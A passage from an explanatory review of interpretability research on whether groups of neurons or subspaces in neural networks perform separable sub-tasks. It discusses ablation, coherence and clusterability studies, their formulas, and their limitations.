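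To test a group of neurons directly, a researcher has to know its sub-task. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cars, buses, cats and dogs, and only its wheel neurons remain in one layer. The network might still separate vehicles from animals perfectly, but it would have to guess between cars and buses and between cats and dogs. Its accuracy across the four classes would be about 50%, which looks like failure even though the group performs its sub-task. Importance is easier to automate because measuring it requires only the network's ordinary test set.

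In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) avoided this difficulty by training networks on several known tasks at once. Their main network is a perceptron with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It receives two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a separate set of outputs for each. Training penalises the size of the weights, which pushes many towards zero.

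After training, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured the mean squared change in each task's outputs. For each task, they kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix that produced the largest changes, excluding any with a change of 10⁻⁹ or less. They then set all the other weights to zero and ran the network again. The group kept for each task consists of weights, not neurons, and extends through the whole network.

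Without the penalty, the groups contained about a quarter of the weights and only partly preserved their tasks. With a strong penalty, they were much smaller but performed almost as well as the whole network. Performance on the other tasks was lower. Shi and colleagues found the same general pattern in 30 training runs, with logical operations and pairs of digit images in place of binary arithmetic, and in a small transformer.

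#### Two results that the method guarantees

The loss of performance on other tasks is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. A weight leading to the outputs for ab can't affect the outputs for a + b, so its score for a + b is zero. By the study's formulas, the group for a + b therefore excludes every weight leading to the outputs of the other four tasks. Those outputs become constants whatever the hidden layers contain, so the network would fail the other tasks even if all five used the same hidden weights.

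The good performance on the chosen task may also be nearly automatic when the penalty is strong. If fewer than a quarter of the weights in a matrix have a measurable effect on the task, the rule keeps all of those and removes only weights whose individual removal changes almost nothing. Removing many such weights could still do damage if their tiny effects added up or if some were backups for one another, but most of the performance would probably survive.

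The size of the groups is more informative. In the sparsest case, the group for a(a + b) contained only about 1.1% of the network's weights. Shi and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random sets of weights of the same size. Such sets would probably perform badly, but testing them would show how much of the group's performance depends on choosing the right weights.

The accuracy figures are also easy to misread because they count individual binary digits, and guessing gets about half of those right, or more when some digits are predictable. For instance, the second-to-last binary digit of a square is always 0. In a smaller experiment with three networks, the whole networks averaged 76.4% accuracy, and the groups kept 95.3% of that. If guessing gives 50%, the groups kept about 86% of the accuracy above guessing.

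#### Specialisation in the hidden layers

A separate measure avoids the problem with the output weights, at least in the hidden layers, where one weight can affect all five tasks. For each weight, Shi and colleagues calculate the share p_r of its total importance that belongs to each task r. They then measure how concentrated these shares are:

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

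A weight that matters equally for all five tasks scores 0, and one that matters for a single task scores 1. If 80% of a weight's importance belongs to one task and 20% to another, it scores 0.6. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with more important weights counting more.

For the weights into the last hidden layer, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. The weights into the first hidden layer remained much less specialised. This is the study's best evidence that hidden weights divide up by task. It also suggests that specialisation depends on how a network was trained, so the result may apply less to the ordinary classifiers that Hod and colleagues tested.

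#### Recombining the groups

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the groups could compute a(a + b) in two new arrangements. In one, the addition group computed a + b, and the multiplication group multiplied the result by a. In the other, two groups computed a² and ab separately, and the addition group added them. Both arrangements did well without further training, and with a strong penalty they matched or exceeded the whole network's performance on the same task.

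This shows that the groups perform functions that are useful outside their original setting, but not that the functions are in separate parts of the network. A network with no separation could also pass the test. A researcher could run the whole network to compute a + b, then run it again to multiply the result by a. If that worked just as well, the only benefit of extracting the groups would be using fewer weights.

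### Asking people

Known sub-tasks can't show whether the proxies find functions that people understand, because in an ordinary network nobody knows in advance what the functions are. The closest evidence is for single neurons. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automatic measure of how well people understand individual units in image models, and checks it against people's answers.

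The measure copies an earlier experiment in which participants saw two sets of photographs, one that strongly activates a unit and one that activates it very little. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one of each kind, activates the unit more. For example, someone who had worked out that a unit responds to wheels would pick the photograph with a wheel. A unit's human score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The existing data covered 767 units from nine models, with answers from 30 people for each unit.

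Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating example sets, q⁺ and q⁻ are the new photographs, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)) - (s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-))\big]\Big)$$

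The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger α moves that probability closer to 0 or 1. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the first set and 0.3 to the second, while the other photograph has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35. The bracket is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and if α is 10, p is about 0.95. The automatic score is the average over 20 such questions. The team used 5% of the units with human scores to set α, the only part of the measure they fitted to those scores.

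#### Agreement with people

Across individual units, the automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.80. This is close to the limit of 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimate from noise in the human scores alone. Each human score is based on 30 answers, so if people would answer correctly 80% of the time in the long run, the score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. When the scores were averaged for each model, the correlation was 0.98.

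They then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. From each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to answer questions about them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation in the new data was 0.85. This is a much stronger test than finding agreement in existing data, and importance and coherence have not been tested this way.

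The automatic score also let the team study more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models that classify images better tended to have less interpretable units. If the same is true of groups of units, screening may become harder as networks improve.

#### From single neurons to groups

Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, and I know of no comparable human study of groups of neurons. Their method should be easy to extend to groups, since they allow a unit to be a weighted combination of several neurons. A researcher could put the activations of a group's neurons on a common scale, add them up, and find the photographs with the highest and lowest totals. Participants would then answer the same kind of questions about the group.

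To test the proxies, a researcher could choose, say, 40 groups that score high on both importance and coherence, 40 that score low on both, and 40 random groups of the same sizes from the same layers. If people understood the high-scoring groups no better than the random ones, the proxies would be a poor guide to what people understand. Adding groups that score high on only one proxy would help show whether using importance as well improves on coherence alone.

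The random groups are essential because people can do well on this test without finding a single theme. If half of a group's neurons respond to wheels and the other half to fur, the strongly activating photographs will include some of each. Participants could learn to pick anything with either feature and get most answers right. The researcher would also have to flip the signs of opposed neurons before summing their activations, as Hod and colleagues did for their pictures.

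A group could get a perfect human score without being a functional module. People would easily understand eight copies of one edge detector, or a group that tracks brightness in a network whose output doesn't depend on brightness. The questions test only whether people can predict what activates the group. To test whether they understand what the group does for the network, a researcher could ask them to predict which photographs the network will mislabel when the group is removed.

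## When sub-tasks and neuron groups do not line up

Importance and coherence both score sets of neurons, so they can reveal a sub-task only if it has its own set. A network might instead use the same neurons for two sub-tasks and still keep the two computations separate. Even a perfect human judge would then find no group of neurons that specialises in either sub-task.

### Two sub-tasks in two neurons

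Suppose a network answers two questions about each photograph: does it show a vehicle or an animal, and is it a day or a night scene? Let v be 1 for a vehicle and −1 for an animal, and let d be 1 for day and −1 for night, with all four combinations equally common. One layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative:

$$h_1 = v + d, \qquad h_2 = v - d$$

The next layer always gives the correct answer to both questions, using the sign of h₁ + h₂, which is 2v, for the first and the sign of h₁ − h₂, which is 2d, for the second.

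If a researcher sets h₁ to zero, the network's answer to the first question depends on v − d alone. This has the right sign when v and d differ, but it is zero when they are equal, which is half the time. In those cases the answer is correct only by chance, so overall accuracy is 75%. Accuracy on the second question also drops to 75%, and setting h₂ to zero has the same effect on both questions.

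The researcher can also remove a direction. On a plot of h₁ against h₂, changing v moves the point along one diagonal and changing d moves it along the other. Subtracting the average of h₁ and h₂ from both activations removes the variation along the first diagonal and leaves d and −d. The network then does no better than chance at detecting vehicles, but it still always detects night.

| Removed | Vehicle or animal | Day or night |
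|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Either neuron | 75% | 75% |
| The diagonal (1, 1) | 50% | 100% |
| The diagonal (1, −1) | 100% | 50% |

Clustering cannot help here, because the two activations are uncorrelated, so their correlation gives no reason to group them, and neither neuron performs a sub-task alone. *Clustering units in neural networks* defends clustering single units by arguing that finding independent subspaces can often be reduced to it. That may be true of many networks, but only if the neurons are already roughly aligned with the subspaces.

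### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity that cover such cases. Given two functions, A and B, they look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates:

$$z = Qh = [z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}]$$

The coordinates in z_A should serve function A and those in z_B function B, while z_res holds everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

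- **Unit-level modularity:** Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q may rotate the space, as in the example above.
- **Linear modularity:** Q may also stretch and shear the space, within limits, as long as the change is reversible.

The last level matters when the directions are not perpendicular. If h₁ = v + d and h₂ = d, no rotation isolates both signals exactly, but the coordinates h₁ − h₂ = v and h₂ = d do.

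To ablate a subspace, a researcher sets its coordinates to zero, converts the result back with the inverse of Q and lets the network continue. Saha and colleagues summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big)$$

The selective falls, Δ^sel, are the accuracy lost on the function that each ablation targets, and the collateral falls, Δ^col, are the accuracy lost on the other function. In the example, assigning one neuron to each question gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Assigning one diagonal to each question gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, the best possible result when guessing is right half the time.

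### Ablating subspaces in recurrent networks

The clearest results come from small recurrent networks, which process their input over many time steps. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

The result depended on the neurons' activation function. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the index was 0.59 for groups of neurons, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 for a general linear map. With tanh, which squeezes activations between −1 and 1, it was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 for a general linear map. A computer search for a better assignment of the tanh neurons raised their index only to 0.08. Testing neuron groups alone would have suggested that the tanh network does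 not separate the two tasks at all.

In another experiment, networks saw noisy motion and colour signals together and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Neither neuron groups nor rotations separated the two jobs, but a linear map did:

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
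| All other directions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index is only about 0.28, but its maximum here is about 0.37 because guessing gets half of these trials right. The last row shows that the remaining directions matter to both jobs.

A flexible enough map might produce a dissociation in any network. To test this, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts in random directions. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps, and 0.010 for maps learned from shuffled motion and colour targets. The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share their core computation, where the best index across all the linear settings was 0.052.

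In the same networks, coherent directions could have little importance. A single direction predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² above 0.999), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Single directions for motion and colour had R² values of about 0.77 and 0.76, and removing them had similarly little effect. Either much of the information is also available in other directions, or the network does not depend on these ones.

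### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues used retrieval scores to test whether content and style dissociate in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models. They did not ablate subspaces in those models and measure behaviour, although their abstract describes the dissociation as occurring "under subspace ablation". In their discussion, they name a behavioural test as a natural next step.

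The images for the vision models showed 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles. Two ratios measure separation, using each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same scene in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Each cell below gives the style ratio and then the content ratio.

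| Model | Neuron groups | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | 1.1, 1.0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 16.1, 5.3 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4, 1.1 | 3.5, 1.6 | 9.9, 3.7 |
| ResNet18 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.2 |

VGG-19 and ResNet18 are also among the designs that Hod and colleagues tested. Content and style share neurons in VGG-19, but a linear map can mostly separate them, whereas no kind of map separated them well in the ResNets.

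For the language models, the score is the right subspace's retrieval accuracy minus the other subspace's, divided by the right subspace's accuracy. A score of 0 means the right subspace has no advantage, and 1 means the other subspace retrieves nothing correctly. In GPT-2 XL, when the task was to retrieve a sentence with the same grammatical template, the score was 0.00 for neuron groups, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.95 for a linear map. For sentences with the same meaning, the scores were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79.

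Controls suggest that these distinctions were not artifacts of the maps. When the content and style labels were shuffled, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1. The method also could not separate an image of a digit from the digit's category, which is correct because the exact image determines the category.

But retrieval tests what a subspace represents, so this evidence is closer to coherence than to importance. A vision model could represent artistic style in a separate subspace without using it to classify anything. The cue direction in the recurrent networks is a reason not to assume that a model uses everything it represents.

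### Applying the proxies to subspaces

Importance is easy to measure for a subspace, since a researcher can remove the subspace and measure accuracy as before. But the problem of false information may get worse. If two ReLU neurons have activations of 3 and 0, removing the component along the diagonal (1, 1) changes them to 1.5 and −1.5, and a ReLU neuron can never produce −1.5. Replacing that component with its average may reduce the problem but won't always remove it.

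Coherence needs a small correction because the visualisation score adds up absolute activations, and that sum depends on the choice of axes. Activations of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but if we rotate the axes so that one points along the activation vector, the coordinates become 5 and 0 and the sum is 5. The vector's length is 5 in both cases, so a score based on length would be safer.

Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions replace random groups as the baseline. This comparison is fair if the method for choosing subspaces doesn't use information about their intended function, just as the clustering by Hod and colleagues didn't. If the method searched for directions that serve a given task, random subspaces are too easy to beat, and a better control is to repeat the entire search with shuffled targets, as Saha and colleagues did.

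The larger drawback is that a person must name two functions before their search can begin, which screening is meant to avoid. A layer has a finite number of neuron groups but infinitely many subspaces, so a screen for subspaces would need another way to propose candidates.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

One response to mixed neurons is to train networks so that their neurons form separate clusters. Golechha and colleagues tried this, using a measure of how separate the clusters are. They assign the neurons in two adjacent layers to k clusters and calculate the share of the squared weights that stays within a cluster:

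$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}(i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster})}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose each of two clusters has one neuron in each layer, with a weight of 3 inside the cluster and 1 to the other cluster. Then C is 18/20, or 0.9. This is higher than the share of absolute weight inside the clusters, 0.75, because squaring makes strong connections count for more.

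With k clusters of equal size and no structure in the weights, C should be about 1/k. A version of the spectral clustering from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) achieved a C of at most about 0.6 for two clusters in a CIFAR-10 classifier, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but only 0.24 with four, slightly below chance (0.25).

Even 0.6 may overstate the separation, because unequal cluster sizes raise the chance level. If one of two clusters contained 72% of the neurons in each layer, chance alone would give 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60.

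#### Training for separation

Golechha and colleagues then rewarded a high C during training. They fixed four equal clusters of neurons in advance, because starting from better clusters gave no lasting benefit. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised C for Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 with completely separate clusters, apparently using the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

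Specialisation was tested by switching off one cluster at a time to see whether it was necessary, then switching off all the others to see whether it was sufficient. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in ordinary networks also specialised in classes. In Gemma-1B, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the extra training, and the separated model performed worse.

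The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the paper gives opposite interpretations of the same figure. According to the main text, only one or two clusters could handle most examples alone in the separated model, but the appendix implies that three could do so for many examples.

In the 2024 workshop version, Golechha and colleagues reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The later paper supports only part of this as a benefit of the training. The circuits did become smaller, since those in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average. Deleting the connections between clusters is unlikely to explain this difference by itself. The team counts 1,024 of these connections, about 0.4% of the network. Four equal clusters in a 64-by-64 weight matrix would actually have 3,072 connections between them, but that is still only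 1.1%.

#### Why the clusters may not specialise

A likely reason is that the separation covers too little of the network. In the image classifier, earlier layers can send a mixture of all features to every cluster, and the output layer can recombine the clusters' outputs. Béna and Goodman's sparsely connected modules did specialise, but they ran in parallel. Sun and Guyon also describe a study of systems that combine parallel modules. Good specialisation was associated with good performance in that study, but ordinary end-to-end training was not enough to produce the specialisation.

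The tests may also have missed some specialisation because they measured whether clusters favour an image class or a category of chemistry question. A cluster that detects wheels, for example, would help with several classes. Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have worked at the wrong level of granularity, and they propose a method that finds sub-tasks without needing them specified in advance. Comparing their clusters with random groups on the visualisation score would be an easy first step.

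### Similar responses and similar effects

Even with whole neurons, the groups depend on what a researcher counts as similar. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording compared measures based on how neurons respond to inputs with measures based on how they affect outputs. One measure of each kind is

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = |\text{cov}(h_i, h_j)|, \qquad S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

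where h is a neuron's activation, y_o is the network's score for class o, and K is the number of inputs x. The first asks whether two neurons vary together. The second asks whether a small change in either neuron would push the class scores in the same or opposite directions.

Suppose two neurons both respond to wheels, but one raises only the score for "car" and the other only the score for "bus". They respond similarly but have different effects (S^out is zero). Conversely, a wheel detector and a windscreen detector that both raise the score for "car" have similar effects but may respond to different photographs.

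The comparison includes one more measure of each kind. The first compares how sensitive two neurons are to changes in each pixel. The second is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both neurons' activations, which is large when the effect of changing one neuron depends on the other. For small changes, this derivative determines how much the effect of changing both neurons together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. It is therefore related to why importances don't add up when neurons compensate for each other.

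The team trained more than 300 multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and clustered each hidden layer using every measure, with and without normalisation. The clustering algorithm set the number of clusters automatically and rarely found more than six in a layer of 64 neurons. Clusters usually agreed well within a family of measures but not between families, including in wider and deeper networks.

Two sets of clusters can differ and still fit the data almost equally well, so the team also tested how well the clusters from one measure scored on another. The two families of measures still disagreed, though training weakly increased their agreement. The team notes that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of similarity may align better in larger models with more structured tasks.

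#### Consequences for importance and coherence

If the best way to group neurons by response differs from the best way to group them by effect, no single partition can be ideal for both the visualisation score and importance. Requiring a group to score high on both may then exclude real modules, such as the parts of the car detector.

The analogy is inexact because importance doesn't require a group's neurons to have similar effects. Two neurons can both be crucial for unrelated reasons.

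Lange and colleagues also found that dropout made clusters much more distinct, especially when neurons were grouped by response. They had expected the opposite. The number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that dropout turns neurons within a cluster into near-copies of each other. The effect was weaker in wider networks. Hod and colleagues used dropout in their main CIFAR-10 networks, so this finding supports the suspicion that near-copies produced much of the coherence there.

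### Interpreting a negative result

If none of a network's candidate groups does better than random groups on either proxy, this way of dividing the neurons, at this scale, did not isolate anything the tests could detect. Deleting one of these groups is therefore unlikely to remove one sub-task and leave the others intact, and studying the groups by hand will probably be a poor use of time.

A network may still keep its sub-tasks separate when they don't line up with groups of neurons. In the tanh networks, the same two tasks gave an index of 0.00 for neurons and 0.47 for subspaces. Failure at both levels, as with the pairs of overlapping tasks, is stronger evidence of shared computation. Even then, the search may have missed a good map, or the functions may not be linearly separable. The ResNets might be an example of the second possibility, since Saha and colleagues suggest that these models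 encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly.

A researcher who can name two likely sub-tasks can check which explanation applies by ablating the best neuron groups and the best subspaces for each. If only the subspaces produce a double dissociation, the sub-tasks are separate and neurons are the wrong units to test. Without named sub-tasks, a negative result on neuron groups can't show which explanation is correct.
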